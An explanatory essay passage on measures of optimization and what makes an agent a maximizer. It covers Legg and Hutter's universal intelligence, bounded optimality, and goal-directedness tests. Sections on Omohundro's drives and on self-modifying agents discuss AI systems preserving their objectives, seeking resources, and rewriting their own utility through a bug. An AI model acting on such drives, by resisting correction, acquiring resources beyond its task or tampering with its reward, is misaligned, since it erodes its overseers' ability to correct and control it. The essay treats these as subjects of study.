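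Counting outcomes makes sense only if they would all be equally likely without the agent. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the count with a default probability, the chance of doing at least this well if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. Both versions use only the ranking of outcomes. If three equally likely outcomes are worth 100, 99 and 0, an agent that reaches the second gets about 0.58 bits. It would get the same score if they were worth 100, 1 and 0, even though the second outcome would then be worth only 1% as much as the best. None of the alternatives the paper considers is satisfactory. One of them, for example, changes with the value of the worst outcome, even if that outcome could never happen.

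### Universal intelligence

Optimization power grades one outcome at a time. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that covers every task a machine could face. They define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and formally as:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, represented as a rule that gives its next action, or the probability of each action, from everything that has happened so far.
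- μ is an environment. It sets the probabilities of what the agent will observe next and how much reward it will get, so the goal is part of the environment.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so it is small for simple environments and large for complex ones.
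- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose there are only two environments, one with a 3-bit description and one with a 10-bit description. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. A specialist that gets 0.9 in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one has a score of about 0.0009. A generalist that gets 0.2 in each has a score of about 0.025, almost 29 times as high. Legg and Hutter similarly conclude that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, has very low universal intelligence because it does extremely well in one fairly complex environment and badly in the others.

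This result depends heavily on the weights. With equal weights, the specialist would beat the generalist 0.9 to 0.4. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses linking intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects this justification. The weights also depend on the programming language used to describe the environments, and Legg and Hutter acknowledge that a different language can change how agents rank.

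Legg and Hutter say that they don't care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside, but the agent with the highest possible score, a theoretical one called AIXI, is also a maximizer by motivation. It considers every environment that fits its experience, weights them as in the formula, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No program can calculate K for every environment, so no computer can run AIXI or calculate an agent's exact universal intelligence. Legg and Veness (2011) set out to approximate this measure in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and noted that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward.

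### Winning and trying to win

Yudkowsky applied an outcome test to reasoning itself in *Rationality is systematized winning*, an April 2009 post on the discussion site LessWrong. The LessWrong Wiki's page of the same name says that the purpose of discussing rationality is to reach truer beliefs and act more effectively, and that there are actual criteria of success. Someone who keeps losing therefore can't defend a method of reasoning just by showing that it looks sensible.

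Several readers thought that this confused winning with trying to win. One argued in the comments on *Rationality is systematized winning* that a rational agent maximizes its expected utility, since it usually doesn't fully control its actual utility. One example from the discussion was a chess player who starts without one of his knights as a handicap, tries to win, and loses. He may well have been rational throughout, because rationality is more about trying than winning. Another example was Kasparov, who tried to win and played highly rationally but lost to Deep Blue.

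Yudkowsky objected that in practice, people use expected performance to excuse ruined plans. Failed trading companies, for example, had blamed the market for doing something that should not have happened even once in the lifetime of the universe. The best reply in the discussion was that these companies should not have expected to do so well, and that the gap between their results and their expectations is a reason to distrust the expectations. A rational agent can lose, but one that keeps losing when it expects to win probably has bad estimates.

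Another problem with saying that an agent's objective is its expected payoff is that the agent could then achieve it by convincing itself that its lottery ticket will win. One reader compared a rational agent to a student who wants full marks in a history exam. The student gives the answers that seem most likely to be right and gets 60 per cent, but his objective was still 100 per cent. This settles most of the dispute, because an agent wants the outcome itself and uses expected value to choose when it doesn't know enough to pick the best outcome directly.

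Later posts on LessWrong moved away from the slogan. *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning* calls it "a bit of a trap" but allows that it was a useful answer to people who stuck to rituals of logic even when these got in the way of their goals. *Rationality and winning* denies that success in life is an important metric for rationality and suggests that slogans like this one cause the confusion.

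### Lucky winners

If 1,024 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, on average one of them will get all ten right. The chance of doing so well by guessing is 1 in 1,024, so the lucky guesser has an optimization power of 10 bits, the same as someone who could foresee the tosses. A high score can even be evidence that nobody was aiming at the result. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* gave the example of an outcome that scores 10 bits when any optimizer that might be present would have achieved at least 100. Luck rarely produces an outcome that good, but it is still the more likely explanation.

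The usual reply is to look at a longer record. The lucky guesser has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of repeating the feat, while someone with foresight would repeat it every time. But a long record is convincing only if we know how many agents started. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If players left their games to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. A firm that has made money for a century could owe its survival to luck, if enough firms started out with it.

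Legg and Hutter discuss a game in which an unintelligent player can, by luck, do better than an intelligent one. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" If you say yes, he gives you the note, and if you say no, he keeps it. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player will be saying yes every time, but the man will shoot anyone who says yes to that note. A player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that an intelligent agent need not succeed in every situation, but should take the actions we would expect to be most likely to succeed. Their formula fits this conclusion because it gives more weight to games with shorter descriptions. A game in which yes always wins the note has a shorter description than one in which the thirteenth yes is fatal.

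Both replies stop judging the agent by its realized payoff. A longer record estimates how well the agent does on average, which is the true-odds standard. Legg and Hutter go further and judge the player on what he could know, which is close to the evidence standard. Alchian needs neither reply, because lucky survivors affect an industry as much as clever ones do. But if we call his lucky travellers maximizers, the label won't help us predict how they will do once the petrol is somewhere else.

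### Hard tasks and strong opponents

The outcome standard compares an agent's result with the best result available to it. Suppose a chess player who starts without a knight scores 15 per cent against an equal, when the best possible play would score 20 per cent. A beginner might score 50 per cent against other beginners, when perfect play would score nearly 100. The beginner scores more points, but the first player does better by the outcome standard because he achieves three-quarters of the best possible score, while the beginner achieves only about half.

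The reply works, but it requires judging the outcome relative to the circumstances. An observer who sees only the 15 per cent doesn't know those circumstances, and so can't tell whether it was close to the best possible.

Optimization power has a similar problem with easy tasks. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two equally accessible buttons, one of which produces the best possible world and the other a taco. If we count all possible worlds, the first button gets an enormous score and the second a much lower one, even though both are equally easy to press. The reader also pointed out that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so the score should depend on where the agent is. A default probability helps with both cases. If an agent with no aims would press one of the buttons at random, the best world scores 1 bit and the taco 0. But the reader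 argued that finding the right default is most of the problem, since it requires knowing how hard each outcome is to reach.

Comparing an agent with its actual rivals is easier, and this is how markets select firms in Alchian's account. But whether an agent counts as a maximizer then depends on who else is competing. The second-best chess program would become a maximizer if the best one stopped playing, even if its own moves stayed the same.

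### Light and the path of least time

Some things reach an optimum without choosing anything. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, gives light as an example. In the seventeenth century, Pierre de Fermat proposed that light travelling between two points takes the path that needs the least time. Suppose a lamp hangs one metre above a pool, and a coin lies one metre below the surface and two metres to the side. A straight line from lamp to coin would cross the surface halfway along. Light is about a third faster in air than in water, so a path with a longer stretch in air can be quicker. The light that reaches the coin takes the fastest path, which crosses the surface about 27 centimetres beyond the halfway point and takes about 1 per cent less time than the straight line.

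Sen calls light's least-time path a case of minimization, which is mathematically the same as maximization, but not of maximizing behaviour, because light presumably makes no choice. The path can also be explained without the total time, since Snell's law gives the bend at the surface from the two speeds and the angle at which the light arrives. With some curved mirrors, light takes a path that is slower than the paths next to it, which would be strange if it were trying to minimize time.

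A defender of the outcome standard could accept that light is a maximizer in a harmless sense. Friedman was willing to say that the leaves on a tree are positioned as if each leaf sought as much sunlight as possible, though he preferred the explanation that leaves grow better where there is more sun, because it belongs to a more general theory. But the label would then also cover a hanging chain, which takes the shape with the lowest potential energy. The defender could instead apply the label only to agents, which select among options. That would exclude light, but it would also make whether something counts as a maximizer depend on how a result came about.

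Yudkowsky suggests a test that stays closer to outcomes. If a coin always lands heads, it adds nothing to say that the coin wants to. Talking about optimization becomes useful when we can disturb a system and no longer predict its next steps in detail, but can still predict where it will end up. A strong chess program passes this test against a weak player, because we can expect it to win after almost any move by its opponent without knowing how. Light fails, because Snell's law already predicts every step. Legg and Hutter's measure would also exclude light in practice, since light could hardly do well across many different environments. These replies still look only at behaviour, but they judge the outcomes an agent would achieve in other conditions, most of which will never arise, instead of the outcome it achieved.

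### A standard that almost nothing meets

Taken literally, the outcome standard counts very few agents as maximizers. A tablebase program qualifies in the endings it covers, as long as its opponent plays perfectly. Stockfish doesn't qualify, because it sometimes loses games it could have drawn. Even AIXI would presumably fail by saying yes to the thirteenth note. The standard is attractive because results are easy to observe, but it is usually impossible to tell whether an agent has met it. As Alchian noted, some action that nobody tried might have been even more successful.

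One reply is that an agent only needs to come close to the best outcome, but an outcome can rank close to the best and still be worth far less. If the best of 1,024 outcomes is worth £1,000 and the second best £10, an agent that reaches the second best scores 9 of the 10 possible bits but gets only 1 per cent of the money it could have. A defender could also drop the yes-or-no label and grade agents, as both measures do. That is useful for comparing two agents, but it leaves open what grade makes an agent a maximizer.

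Friedman offers a way to set the threshold. The formula for bodies falling in a vacuum works well for a compact ball dropped from a roof but badly for a feather. Whether its error is small enough depends on what we want to know and how much more work a better theory would take to use. By the same reasoning, a firm is close enough to maximizing if treating it as a maximizer predicts well enough for the purpose at hand. The bakery that earns £200 a week might then count as a maximizer for an economist predicting how a flour tax would affect the price of bread, but not for a buyer who wants to know whether a better manager could earn more.

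## What is the case for judging by motivation?

An agent that chooses the same way against every opponent may win one game and lose the next. Judged by motivation, it is a maximizer in both games or in neither, and nobody has to work out how many points it could have scored in each. Knowing an agent's motivation also helps predict what it will do in new conditions. An agent that seeks the highest score it can find should switch when it learns of a better option, even if it has never done well before.

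Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer meets this standard by definition, since it always prefers, of the actions it evaluates, the one it expects to lead to the most paperclips. Its utility is the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts, so a clip that lasts two years counts twice as much as one that lasts a year. Yudkowsky claims the agent can be a bounded maximizer instead of an objective one "without changing the key ideas".

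Suppose a paperclip machine has four options. Running unchanged would produce 100 clips, oiling its gears 120, buying better wire 200 and building a second machine 900. The machine considers only the first two, expects 100 clips from running unchanged and 110 from oiling, and so oils its gears. It is a bounded maximizer, although it makes 120 clips out of a possible 900. It would still be one if it had considered building a second machine but wrongly expected it to break down. It would not be one if it expected more clips from oiling its gears but did not oil them.

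The definition leaves open which actions the agent evaluates, how it finds them, how accurate its estimates are and how long it thinks. Taken literally, it even covers a stone, which never evaluates two actions and so never prefers the wrong one. We therefore have to add that the agent compares actions and that these comparisons decide what it does. The requirement is strict for an agent that does compare. An agent would fail if it preferred the higher estimate only nine times out of ten, or if it gave up a single expected clip for something else.

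Yudkowsky's two conclusions, that the agent would keep its objective and seek resources, both need some competence as well as the motive.

### Keeping the objective

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) described several tendencies he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. One is to preserve their goals, since an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions pursue it too.

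Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In one of their models, an agent chooses at every step both an action and the utility function it will use from then on. They concluded that the ability to rewrite itself is harmless if and only if the agent foresees how a rewrite would change its later behaviour and judges the resulting future by its current utility function.

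Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. A bug lets it submit a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. Suppose it expects to average 0.6 points a game as it is, and 0.1 if it no longer cared about the result. What it does depends on how it evaluates the rewrite:

| How the agent evaluates the rewrite | Value of staying as it is | Value of rewriting | Choice |
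|---|---|---|---|
| Foresees the effect and uses its current objective | 0.6 | 0.1 | Stays as it is |
| Foresees the effect and uses the objective it would have afterwards | 0.6 | 1 | Rewrites |
| Uses its current objective but doesn't foresee the effect | 0.6 | 0.6 | Either |

The agent that uses its later objective has a different motive, to get a high reading on whatever measure it will have by then. The agent that doesn't foresee the effect has the same motive as the agent that leaves itself unchanged, but it knows too little about itself to see a reason against the rewrite. Everitt and colleagues also count some accidents as self-modification, such as a Mars rover damaging its computer by running into a rock. A rover could lose its objective this way even if it preferred to keep it.

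Everitt and colleagues assumed that the agent always takes the action with the highest expected value. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens when its choices can fall short of the best by up to a small amount ε. Their agent gets between 0 and 1 units of value at each step, and it discounts the future by multiplying value by a factor γ, which is less than 1, for each step of delay. By step t, the value it can lose is at most about:

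min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ))

The term 1 / (1 − γ) is all the value the agent could get from that step on. If γ is 0.9, it equals 10. If ε is 0.1, the possible loss is then 0.1 at the first step, 0.8 at the 21st, 6.8 at the 41st and the full 10 from the 45th. The loss can grow because forty steps of discounting reduce a loss of 6.8 at step 41 to only 0.1 at step 1. An agent that tolerates errors of 0.1 could therefore accept a rewrite of itself that will later make it neglect most of its original objective. If it couldn't rewrite itself, it would choose again at step 41, when the loss would no longer look small.

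Tětek and colleagues found no such growth in agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong knowledge. With the same γ, an agent whose utility function is off by up to 0.01 at each step can lose at most about 0.2 of the 10 units, and one whose forecasts have an error of 0.01 can lose about 1.7. These agents reject any rewrite that looks worse to them, however slightly, so their errors don't build up.

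Yudkowsky's bounded maximizer resembles the agents with wrong knowledge as long as it compares each rewrite with staying as it is and calculates exactly. But an agent with little time to think may have to use rough figures. If it rounded its estimates to the nearest thousand paperclips, it could overlook that a rewrite would lose 300. We can therefore be fairly confident that a paperclip maximizer keeps its objective when it is merely ignorant, but much less confident when it calculates badly. Tětek and colleagues looked at the worst case, with unlimited self-modification and nobody correcting the agent, and they don't claim that every such agent would do so badly.

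### Seeking resources

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gave the argument about resources in a few lines. Most goals require physical and computational resources, and more resources usually allow better outcomes, so a rational system that maximizes expected utility will develop subgoals related to getting them. For a paperclip maximizer and a supply of steel, the argument has these steps:

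1. More steel would lead to more paperclips.
2. The agent has some way to get more steel.
3. It thinks of getting steel and evaluates it.
4. It predicts that getting steel will lead to more paperclips than its other options.
5. It takes the action that it predicts will lead to the most paperclips.
6. Its attempt to get steel succeeds.

Only step 5 follows from the agent's motive. The first two steps depend on its circumstances, and the others depend on its competence. Consider a program that controls the speed of a machine that bends wire into paperclips. It estimates the output at ten speeds and picks the speed with the highest estimate. It is a bounded maximizer of paperclips, but it will never seek more wire, because speeds are the only options it evaluates. A chess program likewise won't try to get a faster processor, although that would help it win, because it evaluates only chess moves.

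Omohundro avoided this problem in 2008 by restricting his claim to sufficiently advanced systems. Yudkowsky's claim that a bounded maximizer is enough needs a similar restriction, because the wire-bending program meets Yudkowsky's definition of one but considers too few actions to seek anything.

### Finding the motive in a program

To judge a program by its motivation, we need some way to tell what that motivation is. There are at least three accounts of what it means for a machine to have a motive, and a program that plays noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is simple enough to test them on.

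A tic-tac-toe program plays X on a board numbered from 1 at the top left to 9 at the bottom right. It considers only its own next move, scoring a completed line of its own as 1, a completed line for its opponent as −1 and anything else as 0. It plays the move with the highest score and breaks ties by taking the lowest-numbered square. When X has squares 1 and 6 and O has 3 and 5, no move wins at once, so every move scores 0 and the program plays 2. Its opponent then takes 7 and wins along the diagonal.

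On this account, a program's objective is whatever quantity it uses to choose between actions. The noughts and crosses program compares moves by whether they complete a line, so its objective was to win when it played 2. A table that listed a perfect move for every position would never lose, but it would have no objective because it doesn't compare moves.

Shah (2018), in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, argued that searching for the action with the highest score is neither sufficient nor necessary for having a goal. It isn't sufficient because the score could be trivial, as in an agent that chooses actions beginning with the letter A. It isn't necessary because many people pursue goals without a goal built into the brain that they consult for each choice. LessWrong's *Goal-Directedness* adds that simple agents that learn from rewards may go straight from a situation to an action,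 with no explicit goal, and still keep bringing their surroundings to the same state.

An agent might instead count as aiming at something if it is disposed to switch to a better way of getting it when shown one. If a programmer lets the noughts and crosses program look two half-moves ahead, it finds that every move except 7 allows O to win. It then switches to 7, although its scores and its rule for choosing are the same. A programmer could also enter 7 in the table, but could enter a bad move just as easily, whereas a program that aims to win switches only to moves it evaluates as better.

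The reader of Shimi's *Focus* who suggested this kind of test noted that it is easier to run on people than on programs. A chess player can consider a line a friend suggests, but many programs have no way to take advice, and giving a program a deeper search changes the program. An agent may also refuse a better option because it can't see why that option is better.

Shah's own test changes the rules instead of offering a better move. He compares a minimax program that reads the rules of noughts and crosses with a table that plays identically. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the minimax program still plays perfectly, while the table loses to almost anyone. He concludes that only the minimax program looks as if it is trying to win. This result depends on the program reading the rules. The program that played 2 has its scores fixed in its code, so it would keep completing lines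 and losing. Its objective is to get three in a row, which means winning only under the usual rules.

**The intentional stance.** The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that an agent's goals are whichever ones best predict its behaviour. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer. An observer who takes the physical stance works from its electronics and the laws of physics. One who takes the design stance works from its program and assumes that it runs as designed. One who takes the intentional stance assumes that the computer has certain goals and information, works out the most rational move, and predicts that move. Dennett thought that only the intentional stance was practical against the best chess computers of 1971, because even their designers could no longer predict them from the program. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) claims that there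 is nothing more to having beliefs than being reliably predictable in this way.

The intentional stance doesn't work well on the noughts and crosses program. An observer who assumed that the program was rational and wanted to win would expect it to block at 7, but it plays 2. Dennett recommends starting from perfect rationality and revising downward, and he observes that people first look for something the agent didn't know. If the observer assumes that the program doesn't know what its opponent can do next, all five empty squares are equally good, so the observer still can't predict the move. Someone who has read the code can predict it exactly. The intentional stance works better on the perfect table, at least until the rules change, because the table always plays a good move.

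| Account of motive | Program that looks one half-move ahead | Table of perfect moves |
|---|---|---|
| Objective in the selection step | Has one | Has none |
| Switches when shown a better option | Yes | No |
| A goal is the best way to predict its moves | Rarely | Usually, if the table is unavailable |

The intentional stance reverses the other verdicts because it depends partly on how well the agent performs. If an agent reasons badly, an observer who assumes that it reasons well will find it hard to predict. Ignorance makes prediction less difficult than bad reasoning does, because the observer can allow for it if they know what the agent doesn't know.

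Dennett's account also seems to give goals to almost anything. He considers a lectern, whose behaviour we can predict perfectly by supposing that it wants to stay where it is. He excludes it because we already knew it would stay there, so the desire adds no predictive power. But this could make having a goal depend on how much the observer knows. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict people atom by atom and would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to them. Dennett replied that the Martians would miss a real pattern, because a stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different movements of the fingers and voice, all with the same effect on the market.

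*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter condition. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many signals, and no single chemical explanation covers exactly these behaviours. Saying that the animal wants food unites them, which is a good reason to say so. Under this condition, the noughts and crosses program would probably have no goal, since a few lines of code explain everything it does.

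### AlphaGo against AlphaZero

Shimi (2020), in *Focus*, argued that an agent can be trying to achieve a goal even if it consistently fails. Shimi was objecting to some people's use of the intentional stance to find an agent's goals and then predict that the agent will achieve them. The example was AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. It makes sense to describe AlphaGo as trying to win, and it beats most opponents. It would consistently lose to AlphaZero, a later and stronger program from the same company, but it would still be trying to win, just as a bad Go player who usually loses seems no less directed at winning than a good one.

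This argument is strong because AlphaGo chooses its moves the same way whoever it plays. If it stopped having the goal of winning when it played AlphaZero, the goal would be a property of the match rather than of AlphaGo. The argument doesn't count against Dennett, however, because his method predicts that AlphaGo will play moves that are good given the information it has, and such moves can still lose the game.

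Shimi proposed a measure called focus for how much a system is trying to achieve a given goal. It works like this:

1. Define the goal as a set of states, such as all the finished games of Go that the system has won.
2. Define a reward of 1 for every state in this set and 0 for every other state.
3. Collect all the policies that reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, could produce with this reward. Include the weak policies from early in training as well as the best ones.
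4. Choose a measure of distance between policies, such as the share of situations in which they choose different actions.
5. Find the distance between the system's policy and the collection. The system's focus is inversely proportional to this distance.

If one system acts differently from its closest trained policy in 2 per cent of situations and another does so in 10 per cent, the first has five times as much focus. The trained policies include some that have had only a little training, so a weak player can have as much focus as a champion.

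Shimi noticed that the third step admits too many policies. Reinforcement learning can start from any policy, so if it can also stop before doing any training, the collection includes every policy and every system is fully focused on every goal. He suggested requiring enough training to update the value of every state at least once. A reader pointed out that a Go program that had visited every state would be extremely strong, so focus would again depend on competence. If the program instead uses a general formula to estimate values, a single update could change its estimate for every state, and the requirement would exclude almost nothing. Shimi agreed that his condition didn't work and said he had no good replacement.

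Allowing every method of reinforcement learning causes the same problem. Someone could write a method that outputs a fixed policy whenever the goal is to win at Go and trains normally for other goals. The fixed policy would then count as fully focused on winning, even if its moves were absurd.

Focus can also fail to separate different goals. For example, two agents might move along a row of 1,000 squares, where each can step forward or return to the start from any square. The first agent's goal is to reach square 10 and the second's is to reach square 11. Both walk forward from the start, but the first turns back at square 10 while the second takes one more step. If both would turn back on every later square, their policies differ on one square in 1,000. The first agent therefore counts as almost fully focused on square 11, which it never reaches. Anyone who watched a single trip could tell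 the agents apart, so Shimi's reply that behaviour might not distinguish these goals seems wrong. The difference looks small because the measure counts all squares equally, including the 989 that neither agent visits. The policies differ on one of the ten squares that the first agent visits.

A system focused on one goal also counts as focused on any broader goal that includes it. One reader imagined a system that fetches him bananas, which would be fully focused on the goal "fetch me bananas or beat me at chess". The broadest goal includes every possible state, so every policy achieves it and every system is fully focused on it. To fix this, Shimi proposed giving less weight to goals that include more states.

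The reader suggested testing the system in many environments and using its lowest focus across them. One environment would have no bananas, but it would have a chessboard on which the system could give checkmate in one move. A system pursuing "bananas or chess" would give checkmate, while one pursuing only bananas would ignore the board. Shimi doubted that this would help, because he thought focus on a larger goal could never be lower than focus on a smaller goal inside it. But the reader's example seems to be an exception. Without bananas, no policy earns any reward for fetching them, so training favours no policy over another and the system keeps full focus on bananas. Its focus on "bananas or chess" is low because it doesn't give checkmate.

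### How much competence does trying require?

Shimi acknowledged that some minimum competence might be necessary. If someone plays Go badly enough, it becomes debatable whether he is trying to win. A reader added the case of a beginner who breaks the rules. An onlooker might ask what the beginner was trying to do, and knowing that he wanted to win would be little help in predicting his next move.

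One argument for a minimum is that without one, an objective has no definite content. Suppose a program picks the action with the highest "expected paperclips", but a random number generator supplies the figures. The program picks the largest number, as a maximizer should, but the numbers have nothing to do with paperclips. The programmer could rename them "expected staples" without changing what the program does.

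Dennett similarly argues that there isn't much reason to say a simple thermostat's states are about heat, since the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. If the thermostat could also see people shivering, work out that Winnipeg is cold in December and buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer, it would be hard to find any other use for it, and much more reasonable to say that it had beliefs about heat.

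This argument supports only a low standard for an agent's estimates. They have to respond to evidence about its objective for at least some of the options it considers, but they needn't be good enough for it to succeed. The noughts and crosses program meets this standard because it can distinguish a completed line from an incomplete one.

Another reader of *Focus*, who had worked on models of agents with limited computing power, distinguished how well an agent searches from how much it searches. In a chess program, the first depends on the evaluation function and the second is the number of positions examined. If we cut the search from a million positions to a hundred, the program will play worse, but its estimates will still be about who is winning. If we replace its evaluation function with random numbers, its choices will have no connection with winning except where the search reaches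 the end of the game. Whether the program is trying to win therefore depends more on what its estimates track than on how many positions it examines.

The disposition to switch can require much more competence. A beginner who wants to win may reject a grandmaster's quiet move because he can't see what it achieves. A fair test would have to offer him a move he can recognise as better, such as checkmate in one.

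On the intentional stance, an agent has too little skill to count as having a goal when the goal no longer predicts its behaviour better than other descriptions do. There is no exact level of skill at which this happens. Dennett accepts that even with people, when someone is confused or self-deceived, there is sometimes no fact about exactly which beliefs and desires they have. A Go player who makes legal moves but shows no sign of knowing how to win could be another such case.

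## Can "the best it can do within its limits" be defined exactly?

In the example of the £100 prize for factoring 82,717 in ten seconds, anyone can say the winning answer, "181 and 457", in two seconds, but finding it in time is hard. Someone who tried each prime in turn would reach 181 on the 42nd division, which would take three and a half minutes at five seconds a division.

A person who says "I don't know" when the ten seconds are up has missed the best available act, but it seems fair to say he did the best he could. This excuse is hard to state precisely, because in one sense he could have said the right words.

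### Four notions of rationality

Russell and Subramanian distinguished four properties that a designer might want an agent to have. Perfect rationality, one of the four, is the same as the evidence standard, so a perfectly rational agent would name the factors at once. Memory is a problem as well as speed. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calculates that an agent with opinions about just 50 logically independent propositions would need to store probabilities for about 1.1 quadrillion combinations of them, unless it made simplifying assumptions.

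An agent has calculative rationality if it eventually returns the act that would have been right when it started thinking, even if the answer comes too late. The person who tests every prime has this property, although he answers more than three minutes late. So does Russell and Subramanian's chess program that finds the right move but takes 10^50 times too long. With three minutes for a move, it would lose on time, because it would need about 6 × 10^44 years to answer.

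Metalevel rationality takes the time spent thinking into account. For each decision, the agent finds the best combination of computations and the act they lead to. For the factoring prize, the best combination is to divide by 181 first, get exactly 457, and report the result. That takes only one division, but nobody would know to start with 181 without already knowing the answer. Russell and Subramanian make the general point that choosing the best computations also takes time and is often harder than the original problem.

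Bounded optimality is the best-program standard, which ranks programs by their average results. If the prize were always for factoring 82,717, the best program would contain the answer. If the number were a different product of two primes each time, and the machine could manage only two divisions in ten seconds, the best program might try dividing by 2 and 3 and then stop. It would still be the best program for that machine even though it would not win the £100 for 82,717.

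### The formula for the best program

Russell and Subramanian define the bounded-optimal program as:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over every program l in L_M

- M is the machine, which runs the program one time step after another.
- L_M is the set of all programs that M can run.
- l is one of these programs, and l_opt is the best of them.
- E is the set of environments the agent may face, each with a probability.
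- V(l, M, E) is the expected value of running l on M. To calculate it, take the history that results in each environment, find its utility, multiply by the environment's probability and add up the results.
- "argmax" means the program for which this value is highest.

The formula for perfect rationality differs only in that it maximizes over every possible policy, including many that no program on M can produce. Russell and Subramanian call a policy feasible if some program on M produces each act at the right moment. This is a much stricter condition than computability, which only requires a program that produces each act eventually.

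A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory illustrates the definition. That is 67,108,864 bits, so there are 2^67,108,864 possible programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Far fewer of them play legal chess, and at least one of those has the best expected score under tournament conditions. The definition therefore picks out a program that the computer can run, but it gives no practical way to find it.

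### Programs that work to a deadline

Suppose late answers earn nothing. A fast program always answers in time and averages 6 points. A slow one earns 10 points when it finishes in time, but it does so in only 40 per cent of cases, so it averages 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the machine can run only these two programs, the fast one is bounded-optimal, even though the slow one gives better answers when it finishes in time. The slow program would be the better choice only if it finished in time in more than 60 per cent of cases.

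A machine that can run both programs in turn could also run the fast one first, keep its answer, and replace it if the slow one finishes. Suppose the late start cuts the slow program's chance of finishing to 30 per cent, and the fast program's answers are still worth 6 points on average when the slow one doesn't finish. The combination then averages 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2 points, so neither program alone is the best the machine could run.

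Russell and Subramanian studied such combinations in a simulated mail sorter. The machine scanned each letter's postcode and had to send the letter to a bin or reject it before the next one arrived, at an unpredictable time. It could use any of 40 neural networks, and the slower ones were more accurate. A network that ran for one second read 59 per cent of postcodes correctly, one that ran for two seconds 83 per cent, and one that ran for three seconds 93 per cent. If the next letter arrived early, the machine used the answer from the best network that had finished.

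If the deadline were known, the best program would be the most accurate single network that finishes in time. When arrivals were unpredictable, a sequence of networks from fast to slow did better. At the best rate of about six letters a minute, the optimal sequence outperformed the best single network by about 7 per cent on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as arrival times became more variable. An agent that used the best single network would look sensible but fail the best-program standard.

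Comparisons like these can go wrong if someone measures the quality of a program's answers separately from its speed. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, showed that multiplying the share of answers that arrive on time by the average value of all answers is generally correct only if late answers are worth as much as punctual ones. Otherwise the product is too high by:

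t × (1 − t) × (average value of late answers − average value of on-time answers)

where t is the share that arrive on time. Suppose the slow program's 10 points came from a test with no deadline. If it finishes the easy problems in time and they are worth 4, while the late answers to hard problems are worth 14, its average without a deadline is indeed 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 14 = 10. But with the deadline it earns only 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 points, 2.4 less than the simple product.

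Barazandeh and colleagues found this pattern when the language model Claude Haiku 5.5 had to accept or reject simulated laboratory samples. The model could answer directly or reason first, but if it took more than 2.1 seconds, the system rejected the sample. Over 1,200 decisions, reasoned answers that arrived on time gained about 0.05 on average compared with rejecting, while late ones would have gained about 0.25. The simple product predicted that reasoning would do about as well as answering directly, but it delivered less than half as much value. In a repeat with 300 new decisions, the product again overstated the advantage of reasoning, but the two modes did not rank the same way as before. In a separate test without a deadline, reasoning had cut the average loss from bad decisions by 79 per cent. The decisions were artificial, and a larger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, showed no detectable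 gain from reasoning or effect of the deadline.

### Asymptotic bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian worried that strict bounded optimality might be too demanding to yield many general results, because a slightly faster processor or a little more memory could change which program is best. Computer scientists who study running times avoid a similar problem by ignoring constant factors. For example, they treat two methods of sorting n items as equivalent if both take time proportional to n × log n, even if one is twice as fast.

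Asymptotic bounded optimality allows the same slack. A program l has this property if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every n above n₀:

V*(l, kM, n, E) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, E)

Here n measures how complex an environment is, V* is the program's lowest value in any environment of that complexity, and kM is the machine M with k times the speed or memory. In complex enough environments, l running on kM would do at least as well in the worst case as any rival running on M.

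The slack allows a single program to handle any kind of deadline. The program runs the best procedure for a deadline of one second, then two, four, eight, and so on. Russell and Subramanian's example has three procedures, with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and run times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the first 10 seconds, an optimal program runs the first two, reaching a quality of 0.2 after 2 seconds and 0.5 after 7. On a machine four times as fast, the general program reaches 0.2 after half a second and 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. It is never behind the optimal program and is ahead most of the time, even though it has no information about how likely each deadline is.

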